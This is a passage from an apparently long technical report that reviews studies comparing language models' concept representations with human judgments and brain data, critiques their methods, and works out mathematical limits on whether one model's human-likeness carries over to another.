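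With RSA, GPT-3.5's dimensions matched brain activity about 60% as well as the human dimensions did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. With a linear map fitted to each small block of brain tissue, the figures rose to about 90% and nearly 100%. The match was closest in areas that respond especially to places, bodies or faces.

The high figures for the linear map are weak evidence. All three sets of dimensions are linear combinations of the same CLIP features, so a second linear map can recover much the same information from any of them. RSA is the better test here because it depends on how much weight each dimension gets. Gemini's dimensions and the human ones also scored higher on RSA in these areas than an embedding made from CLIP alone, so their weighting of the features is apparently closer to the brain's.

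### How much models differ

Measuring how much models vary in their likeness to people requires more than two models. Studdiford and colleagues report testing 77 open models, though their ranking lists 75 of them, with between 0.1 and 42 billion parameters. They asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 objects from THINGS, in the form "Which item is most similar to *x*: *y* or *z*?" They then used the answers to fit a 30-dimensional vector for each object, placing objects close together if the model often chose them as similar.

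The score is the share of variation in the human embedding that a model's embedding reproduces after the best rotation, shift and uniform rescaling. If *H* is the human table of vectors and *M* the model's, both centred, then

$$R^2=1-\min_{s,\,Q}\frac{\|H-s\,MQ\|_F^2}{\|H\|_F^2}$$

where *Q* is a rotation and *s* a number. Scores ranged from 0.025 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, to 0.492 for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 14B. CKA and RSA gave almost the same ranking, with correlations of at least 0.97 between the measures across models.

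Both the high and low ends of this range are hard to interpret, because choosing the best rotation gives even unrelated data a positive score. For two random sets of 128 points that vary equally along 30 dimensions, that score would be about 0.16. Embeddings that vary mainly along a few dimensions have a lower chance level, so GPT-J can score as low as 0.025. Studdiford and colleagues don't report scores for shuffled objects, which would show each model's chance level, so it's unclear whether the 21 models below 0.15 resemble people at all.

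The highest possible score is also unknown. People looked at photographs and picked the odd one out, whereas the models compared two words with a third, and the researchers used different algorithms to fit the two sets of choices. Some of the words are ambiguous. The list includes *mouse* as an animal, but the definition beside it describes the computer device, and *tank*, *bow* and *fly* also have several meanings. People who took the models' version of the test might score well below 1, so 0.49 doesn't mean that the best model is only half like people.

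The table gives scores for some models before and after instruction tuning.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.126 | 0.321 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.299 | 0.414 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.179 | 0.241 |
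| Llama 2 7B | 0.122 | 0.160 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |
| T5 11B (tuned version: FLAN-T5 XXL) | 0.095 | 0.302 |

The 17 highest-ranked models are all instruction-tuned and score between 0.41 and 0.49, although they come from five developers (Alibaba, Microsoft, Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI). Base models vary much more, from 0.025 to 0.406. Most of the variation in scores is therefore between models that can follow instructions well and those that can't. Some tuned models also score low, including Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B. Two models with the same score may still resemble people in different ways.

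The ranking gives a low score of 0.087 to "gpt-oss-20b", but it is unclear which model this is. OpenAI released a model with that name in 2025, while the paper's list of models gives the entry the reference and dimensions of GPT-NeoX-20B, an untuned model from 2022. The score is therefore not evidence that a recent OpenAI model is unlike people.

### Does instruction tuning change the concepts?

Studdiford and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a model's score from all its recorded properties at once, with a separate baseline for each model family. Instruction tuning had the largest effect, adding about 0.13 to the score. They conclude that it brings a model's representations closer to people's. In plots of the embeddings, tuned models group the objects more tightly by category.

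The scores could also rise because tuning makes models better at answering the test questions. A base model predicts how a text continues, so it may follow a question with another question or an irrelevant word. Its answers, and the embedding fitted to them, are then partly noise, even if the model's internal vectors are human-like. Scores for two similar models suggest this explanation. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B scores 0.104 and that of the older Qwen2 7B scores 0.294, but after tuning they score 0.459 and 0.446. It seems unlikely that the newer base model organises objects much less like people than the older one does.

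Lee and colleagues found that tuning hardly changes the relations among Llama 3's token embeddings, which supports the same explanation, though hidden states may change more. Comparing the hidden states of a base model and a tuned one for these 128 objects would help settle the question, but Studdiford and colleagues used only answers. They argue that nobody knows which layers to compare across model families, and that people and models should take the same test.

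Test-taking is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the scores also follow general knowledge. Across models, they correlated at 0.74 with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied, difficult reasoning tasks, and at 0.68 with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The two benchmarks correlated at only 0.44 with each other. By an estimate from these three correlations, the benchmarks together would account for about 70% of the variation in scores. To score well, a model seems to need both some general ability and a tendency to answer as asked.

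Studdiford and colleagues also tested a few models after successive stages of tuning. OLMo 2 13B's score rose from 0.299 to 0.392 after training on example answers, to 0.406 after training on preferred answers, and to 0.414 after reinforcement learning. The 7B version's score rose from 0.179 to 0.347 and then 0.357, but fell to 0.241 after the last stage. Such a drop in a model that still follows instructions is another reason not to give small differences in the ranking too much weight.

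The researchers mislabelled their figures for Llama 3.1 8B. They give 0.358 for the base model, but in the full ranking that is the score of Tulu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from Llama 3.1 by instruction tuning. The 0.424 they give for the last stage is the score of Meta's own tuned version. This sequence therefore doesn't show what tuning does to a base model, and it distorts the averages they plot for each stage.

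### Size, architecture and images

Larger models scored higher on average, with a correlation of 0.45 between the number of parameters and the score. In the regression, the length of the hidden states had a clear effect of its own, but the number of parameters did not. These two properties rise together, and about 75 models are too few to separate the effects of 16 overlapping properties reliably.

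Comparisons within a model family are easier to interpret. Google's instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 models scored 0.111, 0.199, 0.265 and 0.302 as their size rose from about 0.1 to 11 billion parameters. The original T5 models, which lack that tuning, scored 0.103 at 3 billion and 0.095 at 11 billion, so the larger model did no better. Among the tuned Gemma 3 models, the score was very low at 270 million parameters, but the 4B, 12B and 27B models reached 0.438, 0.431 and 0.460. In tuned models, size seems to improve the score up to a few billion parameters and to make little difference beyond that.

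Several of the weaker effects are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. The correlation between the score and the number of attention heads (parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens) is 0.52 in the main text but 0.11 in the appendix. The correlation with the amount of training text is 0.33 in the main text and 0.25 in the appendix. The abstract lists the size of the attention heads among the most important properties, but head size was not significant in the regression.

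Most of the models have the standard design of current language models. The others are mainly T5 models, which use one network to process the input and another to write the output, and Mamba models, which handle long texts without attention. Studdiford and colleagues found no clear effect of these design differences. The two original Mamba models scored only 0.083 and 0.077, but they are small and untuned. A 7-billion-parameter Falcon model with the Mamba design scored 0.224.

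Studdiford and colleagues found in a simple comparison that training on images as well as text made no difference. Their regression put multimodal models about 0.10 lower, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true difference could be close to zero. Du and colleagues found more human-like dimensions in Gemini than in GPT-3.5, but Gemini received photographs, and the two models differ in many other ways. Because Studdiford and colleagues used only words, their result suggests that image training doesn't change how a model judges named objects. A model that receives pictures of the objects may still judge them more as people do.

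### When the task changes

All these scores come from one kind of question, and a model might organise the same objects differently in another task. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three methods to estimate how similar people find the items. Dutch-speaking Belgians had listed and checked features of each item, such as "has claws". Eighteen Americans did a triplet task, and ten others rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7.

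GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, did the same three tasks. The researchers reduced each result to a three-dimensional embedding. They measured agreement between two embeddings as the share of variation they had in common after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and pair ratings | 0.84 | Below 0.5 |
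| Triplets and pair ratings | 0.72 | Below 0.5 |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that people use a common core of concepts across different tasks, and that a language model may not. They suggest that a model's vectors depend so much on context that a word has no stable meaning outside it.

Most of the inconsistency comes from the pair ratings. GPT-3's features and triplets agree with each other as well as people's triplets and ratings do. When GPT-3 and people did the same task, their agreement was 0.89 for features and 0.80 for triplets, but 0.51 for ratings. GPT-3 may have been bad at expressing similarity as a number. It also seems to have accepted features too readily when it checked them. It had listed 786 true combinations of an item and a feature, but when asked about all 17,400 possible combinations, it accepted 7,845.

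High agreement is easy to reach when the items are tools and reptiles. If the difference between these groups accounts for 95% of the variation in two embeddings, the embeddings score at least 0.90 even if nothing else in them matches. The human embeddings separated the groups strongly and showed little structure within them, so the score of 0.96 is weak evidence that people's finer distinctions stay the same across tasks.

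The two models for which Suresh and colleagues compared tasks, GPT-3 and FLAN-T5 XXL, are now mainly of historical interest. In the later ranking by Studdiford and colleagues, FLAN-T5 XXL comes 35th with a score of 0.302, while the best models score over 0.45. Newer models are clearly better at the triplet task, but the ranking doesn't measure whether they are more consistent across tasks. The closest later evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.55 between Llama 3.1's answers and its vectors. Because this compares answers with internal states, it doesn't repeat the earlier experiment. A likeness found with triplets may therefore still depend on the task, even within one model.

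### Categories and their typical members

People consider some members of a category better examples of it than others. An orange seems a better example of fruit than a squash, and a dress a better example of clothing than a bandage. Psychologists call this typicality. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reflect typicality, using classic experiments from the 1970s in which people rated 1,049 items from 34 categories.

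Shani and colleagues clustered items by their vectors in each of more than 40 models and compared the clusters with human categories. They scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The score averaged about 0.45 for token embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer, and every model did better than chance.

BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Choosing the best layer can't explain this, because doing so favours models with many layers. The older word vectors word2vec and GloVe also came close to recent models' best scores. Sorting objects roughly into human categories evidently doesn't require a large or recent model.

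The models agreed less with people about typicality. For most models, scores derived from the vectors had a rank correlation below 0.2 with people's ratings. BERT and similar models did somewhat better, but their correlations were still modest.

However, the typicality figures come from token embeddings. In the Llama 3 models, hidden states seemed to match human ratings of words better than token embeddings did, so typicality may be clearer in later layers. A model's answers can also differ from what its vectors suggest, as they did in Llama 3.1. A model might correctly answer that an orange is a more typical fruit than a squash, even if its vector for *squash* is at least as close to those for other fruit as its vector for *orange* is. The low correlations are therefore good evidence about the distances between token embeddings, but much weaker evidence about what the models can distinguish.

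Shani and colleagues explain the gap between categories and typicality by a difference in aims. They argue that language models compress information as efficiently as possible, whereas human categories keep details that are useful in varied situations. To measure this, they add the number of bits needed to specify an item's cluster to the spread of the vectors within clusters:

$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\|e_i-\bar e_c\|^2$$

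Here $I(X;C)$ is the information that the clusters *C* carry about the *n* items *X*, $e_i$ is an item's vector, $\bar e_c$ is the centre of its cluster, and β sets the balance between the two terms. By this measure, the models' clusters are more efficient than human categories.

The method may favour the models. Shani and colleagues form the clusters with k-means, which tries to minimise the second term, the spread within clusters, for a given number of clusters. The 1970s experiments provide ratings but no vectors for people, so the researchers may have scored the human categories with the models' vectors. If so, those categories would almost automatically have a larger spread, because nobody chose them to fit these vectors. A fairer comparison would also measure both groupings in a space fitted to human judgments, such as the THINGS embedding, where the human categories might be more efficient.

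## Knowledge that people get through the senses and movement

People learn what a flower is partly by seeing, smelling and touching flowers. A language model trained only on text has to rely on what people write about them. If writing leaves out some of what people know, all text-trained models may have the same gap. They would then resemble one another partly because they lack the same knowledge, so a high similarity between two models would be weaker evidence that they resemble people.

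### Eighteen scales for 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of words with two large collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words. The study used seven of the scales: valence, dominance, arousal, size, association with gender, concreteness and imageability. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated nearly 40,000 words from 0 to 5. Six scales measure how strongly people experience what a word refers to by touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision or interoception (sensations from inside the body). Five more measure how much they experience it through actions of the foot or leg, hand or arm, mouth or throat, torso, or rest of the head. The two collections share 4,442 words.

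The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. Each model rated the words four times, with nearly the same instructions as the human raters. On the Lancaster scales, the models' first responses were that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers changed the question to how much "human beings" experience each thing.

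All the results come from the models' answers, not from their hidden states.

### Weaker for the senses, weakest for movement

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study with only the two OpenAI models, reports some of the rank correlations with people's average ratings.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 |
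| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Imageability | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Median of the seven Glasgow scales | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the eleven Lancaster scales | 0.35 | 0.57 |

For example, both models' ratings of the word *flower* are fairly close to people's for emotion and mental imagery, but differ clearly on the scales for the senses and movement. Texts often mention flowers alongside joyful words, so a model can learn that they are pleasant. It is harder to learn from text how strongly people experience a flower by smelling or holding it.

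The later version also tests, on each scale, whether each model agrees with individual people less than people agree with one another. It finds no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 cases for the Glasgow scales (four models, seven scales), 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. The six such cases for the senses and movement all involve GPT-4.

This standard is fairly easy to meet, because individual ratings are noisy. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.36, a model could agree with people as well as people agree with one another, even if its ratings correlate at only 0.6 with the noise-free average. So GPT-4's six successes don't show that it has everything people know about touch or vision.

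Xu and colleagues also used RSA, which takes several scales into account at once. For example, pasta and roses may both have strong smells, but pasta is closer to noodles when the other senses are included. The table gives the correlation between a model's distances and an individual person's, averaged over people and then over each developer's two models.

| Models | Glasgow scales | Senses | Movement |
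|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| PaLM 2 and Gemini | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

For OpenAI's models, scores for the senses are almost as high as those for the Glasgow scales, and only the scores for movement are much lower. For Google's models, scores for both the senses and movement are very low. These comparisons don't include a human ceiling, so part of the drop could be because people agree less with one another about movement than about emotion.

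The wording of the question may also matter, since it isn't obvious what it means to experience *justice* through the torso. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.88 with another set of human ratings, on how people grasp objects, compared with 0.66 for the Lancaster scale for the hand and arm. GPT-4 had evidently learned a good deal about some kinds of movement, at least for familiar objects.

### Did training on images help?

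GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the vision and imageability scales, and Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images was a major reason. But GPT-4 is newer and presumably larger, and OpenAI has published little about how the two models differ. The researchers couldn't vary image training while keeping size fixed, so they looked at which scales improved. A general improvement might help on all scales, whereas training on images should help most on those related to vision.

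For each scale *f*, they measured its relation to vision, $v_f$, as the size of the correlation between people's ratings on *f* and on the vision scale. This is 0.69 for imageability and 0.62 for concreteness, but about 0.01 for taste. They then fitted a line to the improvement on all 18 scales:

$$\operatorname{artanh}\big(r_f^{\text{GPT-4}}\big)-\operatorname{artanh}\big(r_f^{\text{GPT-3.5}}\big)\approx a+b\,v_f$$

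Here $r_f$ is a model's correlation with people on the scale. The function artanh stretches differences near 1, where improvement is harder. An improvement from 0.26 to 0.91 counts as 1.26, and one from 0.90 to 0.93 counts as 0.19. A scale's relation to vision accounted for 70% of the variance in the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM 2 to Gemini. As a control, the 2023 version used each of the other scales as the reference instead of vision. The pattern became weaker the less the new reference had to do with vision.

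This control shows that the improvement was concentrated in scales related to vision. It doesn't show that images caused the improvement, because a larger or better-tuned model could improve most on the same scales. GPT-3.5 had a lot of room to improve on vision and imageability, where it started at 0.27 and 0.26.

The imageability score is also suspiciously low. People's ratings of imageability and concreteness are usually very similar, with a correlation of 0.93 for the German nouns discussed two sections earlier. If the correlation is nearly as high in English, GPT-3.5 could have scored above 0.6 on imageability by repeating its concreteness ratings. It probably misinterpreted the question or used the scale badly, and a model can improve at both without being trained on images.

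Other models give more reason to doubt the explanation. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on text alone, performed comparably to GPT-4. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on scales from the same two norms. It also found lower correlations for the senses, but the three models that accept images did no better on vision than the others. These were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 11B, though Llama is a poor test because Meta left the language model's weights unchanged when it added image input.

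*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 models on a different set of more than 1,700 questions and found no advantage for those trained on images. The models did worst on vision, the sense that images should help with most. Training on images also made no clear difference in the triplet task when the objects were given only as words. Images may still have helped GPT-4, but comparing it with GPT-3.5 can't separate the effect of images from the effect of size or tuning.

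### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A low correlation can mean that a model lacks the information, or that it has the information but doesn't use it when rating words. Text contains some information about what people perceive, as Huh and colleagues found for colours.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's Lancaster ratings of 2,358 English words and evaluated it on a set of 1,572. Before tuning, its ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, although it accepts images. Tuning raised its RSA score from 0.192 to 0.724, and its correlation with people's ratings exceeded 0.8 on seven of the eleven scales. The correlation for taste rose less, from 0.36 to 0.56, perhaps because most words score near zero on that scale, which leaves the model little to learn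 from.

Ratings of one set of words can teach a model how people experience other things only if the model already has related information about those things. The gains also transferred between languages. Tuning on Dutch ratings raised the RSA score for English words to 0.577. The score for movement rose from 0.105 to 0.345, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. But tuning on questions and answers, a different format from ratings, helped much less.

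Much of the information that GPT-4o-mini seemed to lack was therefore probably present in some form, and tuning trained it to use this information in its ratings. Muttenthaler and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers: applying a linear map fitted to human judgments made the networks match people more closely.

### Ten attributes of words from stories

Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, looked for the gap between models and people in social and emotional meaning as well as in the senses. Twenty people rated 766 Mandarin nouns and verbs from eight stories on ten attributes: perception, movement, space, time, socialness, animacy, emotion, attention, causality and drive (motivation). GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each rated the same words five times.

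For each model and each person, the researchers made a table of how similarly the ten attributes were distributed over the words, then compared the tables by RSA. The other four models all resembled people more than GPT-3.5 did. A model's position in the order above, numbered from 1 to 5, explained 15.8% of the variance in similarity, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40.

This is weak evidence about model size. The regression has 100 points, one for each pairing of a model and a person, but only five models. OpenAI hasn't published their sizes, so their order relies on outside estimates, and Hong and colleagues treat that order as a rough stand-in for capability. The models also differ in training data and tuning, and possibly in whether they trained on images.

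Agreement with people on single attributes generally rose in the same order, except for emotion and animacy. The tables also differed systematically, with animacy distinct from the other attributes in the models' tables and space distinct from the others in people's.

However, this difference may partly reflect how people and models use the scales. Hong and colleagues compared attributes by cosine without first subtracting the average ratings. If ratings on two scales are unrelated, with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, their expected cosine is about

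$$\frac{m_1}{\sqrt{m_1^2+s_1^2}}\cdot\frac{m_2}{\sqrt{m_2^2+s_2^2}}$$

For people's ratings, the factor is 0.85 for space and between 0.88 and 0.99 for the other nine attributes. Space would therefore stand apart even if none of the ratings were related, because most words score close to 1 on it and a few, such as *airport*, score much higher. Animacy could stand apart in the models' tables for a similar reason, if the models tend to rate words either very high or very low on it.

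### Brain activity shared by a speaker and listeners

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the ratings could account for brain activity that people share. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, to record the brain activity of one speaker telling the eight stories and then of 22 people listening to recordings of the stories.

The analysis first estimated the part of the speaker's brain activity that followed the word ratings. It then used this part to predict the listeners' activity, beyond what the sounds and pitch of the speech could predict. Human ratings and all five models' ratings predicted the listeners' activity better than random ratings did, and the human and model ratings did not differ significantly in how well they did so.

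Equal accuracy doesn't mean that the ratings predict the same part of the activity. To measure how much the predictions had in common, Hong and colleagues added one of a model's attributes to all ten human ones and computed

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{R^2_{\text{people}}}{R^2_{\text{people + model}}}$$

An overlap of 1 means that the model's attribute adds nothing to the human ratings. The average overlap increased along the order of models ($R^2=0.390$). Emotion had the lowest overlap, which did not differ significantly among the five models. Another measure compared how each attribute's predictions were spread over the brain, and it showed the largest difference between models and people for animacy.

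Hong and colleagues conclude that models differ from people most in animacy, emotion and socialness, because these depend on feeling and social life. The evidence for socialness is weaker, since socialness added significantly to the human ratings in only two of the five models. The emotion result also seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that their models matched people very well on valence.

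The way the study prepared the emotion ratings may explain this. The researchers converted people's ratings from a scale of −6 to 6 to a scale of 1 to 7, so a neutral word scores 4, whereas a word unrelated to space scores 1. People's average emotion rating is then about 4.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.4. The researchers also set every attribute to 0 between rated words, so the emotion signal mostly records whether a noun or verb is being spoken. If the models also rated most words as nearly neutral, their emotion signals would be almost the same and could improve the prediction while containing little information about emotion. Random emotion ratings centred on 4 would be a good control.

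### Do the models differ from people in the same way?

The data are consistent with this but don't establish it. A low correlation with people shows how much a model differs from them, but not in which direction. If two models each correlate with people at 0.35, the median for GPT-3.5 on the Lancaster scales, they could correlate with each other anywhere from −0.76 to 1. If both correlate with people at 0.90, as GPT-3.5 does on valence, they must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. Where models are least like people, their similarity to one another therefore has to be measured separately.

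Some evidence suggests that models differ from people in similar ways. All the models that Xu and colleagues tested did worse on the senses and movement than on most of the Glasgow scales. Animacy also stood apart in the models' tables but not in people's. Either overlapping training text or similar tuning could produce this pattern.

Models can also fail in different ways. People give *lemon* an average rating of 4.45 out of 5 for taste. Conde and colleagues got 4.49 from GPT-4o but 0.01 from Gemma 2 9B, although plenty of text describes how lemons taste. In the brain study, the attributes that added to the human ratings differed from model to model. Only emotion did so in all five models, and this may be due to how the scale was converted.

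Researchers could test directly whether models differ from people in the same ways by subtracting people's average rating of each word from each model's rating and checking whether the differences correlate between models. Using the same human average for both models would inflate the correlation, because any error in that average would appear in both sets of differences. Researchers could avoid this by splitting the human raters into two groups and comparing each model with a different group. Xu and colleagues have published their models' ratings, and individual people's Lancaster ratings are also public, so this test wouldn't require new data for the senses and movement.

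## Whether one model's likeness to humans carries over to another

Suppose model A arranges a set of words much as people do, and model B arranges the same words much as A does. B may still not arrange them much as people do. Likeness is a matter of degree, and A can moderately resemble both people and B even when B doesn't resemble people at all. If likeness did carry over, it would save researchers a lot of work, since they can't repeat every comparison with people for every new model.

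### Why one might expect it

The best reason to expect one model's likeness to humans to carry over to another is that people and models form concepts from the same world and the same language. Dogs are more like wolves than like trucks in most ways that help predict what happens next, so any good learner has a reason to group dogs with wolves. People's words follow such groupings, and language models learn from what people write. If one model resembles people because both learned from this common source, then another model that learned from it should resemble them too.

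John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, proposed the most general form of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference to anything far away. The molecules in a box of gas, for example, affect the rest of the room almost entirely through a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth hypothesizes that most systems have short summaries like these, that a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same ones, and that everyday human concepts such as *tree* are among them.

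Wentworth and David Lorell later gave conditions under which two learners provably agree. Suppose that one learner's summary *S* can be worked out from either of two separate parts of a system, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that the other learner's summary *T* accounts for everything the parts have in common, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once *T* is known. Then *T* determines *S*, because a quantity that two independent things each fix completely cannot vary. If both summaries meet both conditions, each determines the other.

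The two learners would then have the same information but might arrange it differently. For example, if one thermometer shows degrees and another shows the square of the degrees, either reading can be calculated from the other (above zero), but temperatures that are evenly spaced on the first are unevenly spaced on the second. So even if the hypothesis is true, two models may score high with a flexible map and much lower with RSA. The proof also assumes that both learners make the same predictions about what they observe, which text-trained models and people don't do for touch or smell.

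The hypothesis matters for ontology identification, the AI alignment problem of finding which parts of an AI system's internal model correspond to the things people care about. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations*, a forum review of the neuroscience literature, examined the question for this reason and reached no strong conclusion.

### What two correlations allow

Let $r_{AB}$ be the correlation between the similarity matrices of A and B, $r_{AH}$ the correlation between A's matrix and people's, and $r_{BH}$ the one that nobody has measured. If all three use the same pairs of items, then

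$$r_{BH}=r_{AB}\,r_{AH}+p\,\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{AH}^2)}$$

Here *p* is the partial correlation of B with people given A, which is the correlation between the parts of B's and people's similarities that A's can't predict. It can take any value from −1 to 1, whatever the first two correlations are.

| A with B | A with people | Lowest possible B with people | If *p* = 0 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
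| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The lower limit is easier to see with angles. If we subtract the mean from each list of similarities, the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between them. The angle between B and people is at most the angle between B and A plus the angle between A and people. Correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 correspond to angles of about 37 and 53 degrees, which add up to 90 degrees, so $r_{BH}$ could be as low as 0. A positive $r_{BH}$ is therefore certain only if the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees, which happens when both correlations are positive and $r_{AB}^2+r_{AH}^2>1$.

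Model A can resemble both model B and people even if B doesn't resemble people, without either model being unusual. Suppose meaning and spelling are unrelated. If A's similarities depend equally on both, people's only on meaning, and B's only on spelling, then A correlates at 0.71 with both B and people, while B and people correlate at 0, the lowest value the other two correlations allow. GPT-2's token embeddings are something like B, since the distances between German nouns in them followed length and spelling.

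The formula works for any three lists of numbers about the same items, so it also covers single scales such as kind–cruel. In Gemma 3, words' scores on such scales correlated with people's ratings at 0.3 to 0.7. If that correlation is 0.6 for one scale, another model's scores would have to correlate with Gemma's at 0.94 or more to guarantee a correlation of even 0.3 with people's ratings. If it is only 0.3, the second model's scores would have to correlate with Gemma's at more than 0.95 to guarantee any positive correlation with people's ratings.

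### Is the worst case likely?

Guarantees are a strict standard, and the true value will usually be well above the minimum. Suppose that A, B and people have just one thing in common and otherwise differ in unrelated ways. If *a* is A's correlation with this common structure, then

$$r_{BH}=\frac{r_{AB}\,r_{AH}}{a^2}$$

Since $a^2$ is at most 1, the result is at least as high as the value in the *p* = 0 column of the table. A captures the common structure imperfectly, and B may capture some of what A misses.

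Du and colleagues compared two open models' answers and vectors with people's judgments of 48 objects, which allows a check. For Llama 3.1 8B, the answers correlated at 0.55 with the vectors and at 0.51 with people. Given only these two numbers, the correlation between the vectors and people could have been anywhere from −0.44 to 1.00, and it would be 0.28 if *p* were zero. It was 0.49, so *p* is about 0.29. For Qwen2-VL, *p* is about 0.23. Both values are positive, but each comes from measuring one model in two ways rather than from comparing two models.

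The worrying case is one where A and B share something that people lack. Suppose A correlates at 0.6 with the human structure and at 0.7 with some unrelated quirk of written text, while B correlates with the same two at 0.2 and 0.9. If A and B have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.75. Yet B correlates with people at only 0.2, less than half the 0.45 expected if *p* = 0. One such quirk could be the lack of some sensory information in text.

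### CKA, neighbours and linear maps

Linear CKA is also a cosine, between two centred tables of inner products, so it has the same lower limit as a correlation. If A scores 0.9 with both B and people, B must score at least 0.62 with people. But part of a raw CKA score can be due to chance. If A scored 0.84 with both B and people by chance alone, as large tables of random numbers can, B would still have to score at least 0.41 with people, but that wouldn't be evidence that B resembles them. Calibration removes the chance part, but calibrated scores are no longer cosines, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

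Neighbour overlap has a simpler limit. Let $s_{AB}$ be the share of their *k* nearest neighbours that A and B have in common, and define $s_{AH}$ and $s_{BH}$ in the same way. For any item, the neighbours that A shares with B and those that A shares with people both come from A's own list of *k*. If the two shares add up to more than 1, some neighbours must be in both groups, so

$$s_{BH}\;\ge\; s_{AB}+s_{AH}-1$$

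If A's overlap with B is 0.8 and its overlap with people is 0.6, B's overlap with people must be at least 0.4. Correlations of the same size don't guarantee any positive correlation between B and people. But real overlaps are rarely that high. The trained models that Usama and Chang compared on reasoning problems had an average overlap of 0.435. At that level, A would have to share more than 56.5% of its neighbours with people to guarantee any overlap between B and people.

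When similarity is measured with fitted linear maps, a close match between models A and B doesn't guarantee that any of A's likeness to humans carries over to B. Suppose people's ratings of kindness depend on a single direction in A, and this direction accounts for 1% of the variance of A's vectors. A linear map from A predicts the ratings perfectly. If B contains everything in A except that direction, a linear map from B reproduces 99% of A's variance but can't predict the ratings at all.

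### Why the published figures don't combine

A model-to-model score from one paper and a model-to-human score from another can be combined in the formula only if both use the same items, because the similarity of two models can change a lot with the items. The two imaginary models at the start of this report correlated at 0.97 over all pairs of *dog*, *cat*, *car* and *truck*, but at 0.43 over the four pairs of an animal with a vehicle. If A's correlation with people is 0.6, the first figure guarantees that B's is at least 0.39. The second gives a lower limit of −0.46, so it doesn't guarantee that B resembles people at all.

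The scores must also come from the same vectors or answers. Instruction tuning hardly changed the relations among Llama 3's token embeddings, but it more than quadrupled Qwen2.5 7B's score for similarity to people in the triplet task. If tuning changed the relations among Qwen's embeddings as little as it changed Llama's, two models can have nearly identical relations among their embeddings but differ greatly in how closely their answers resemble people's.

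Studies also differ in what they mean by "human-like". In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) compared about twenty language models, all now old, with Wikidata, a large volunteer-maintained database of facts. They learned a rotation from each model's word vectors to vectors that other researchers had fitted to Wikidata's network of entities and relations. In all four model families, larger models generally matched Wikidata better. For the best model, the right entity was among the 50 candidates nearest to the rotated word vector, out of 4,000, more than 60% of the time, compared with 1.25% by chance.

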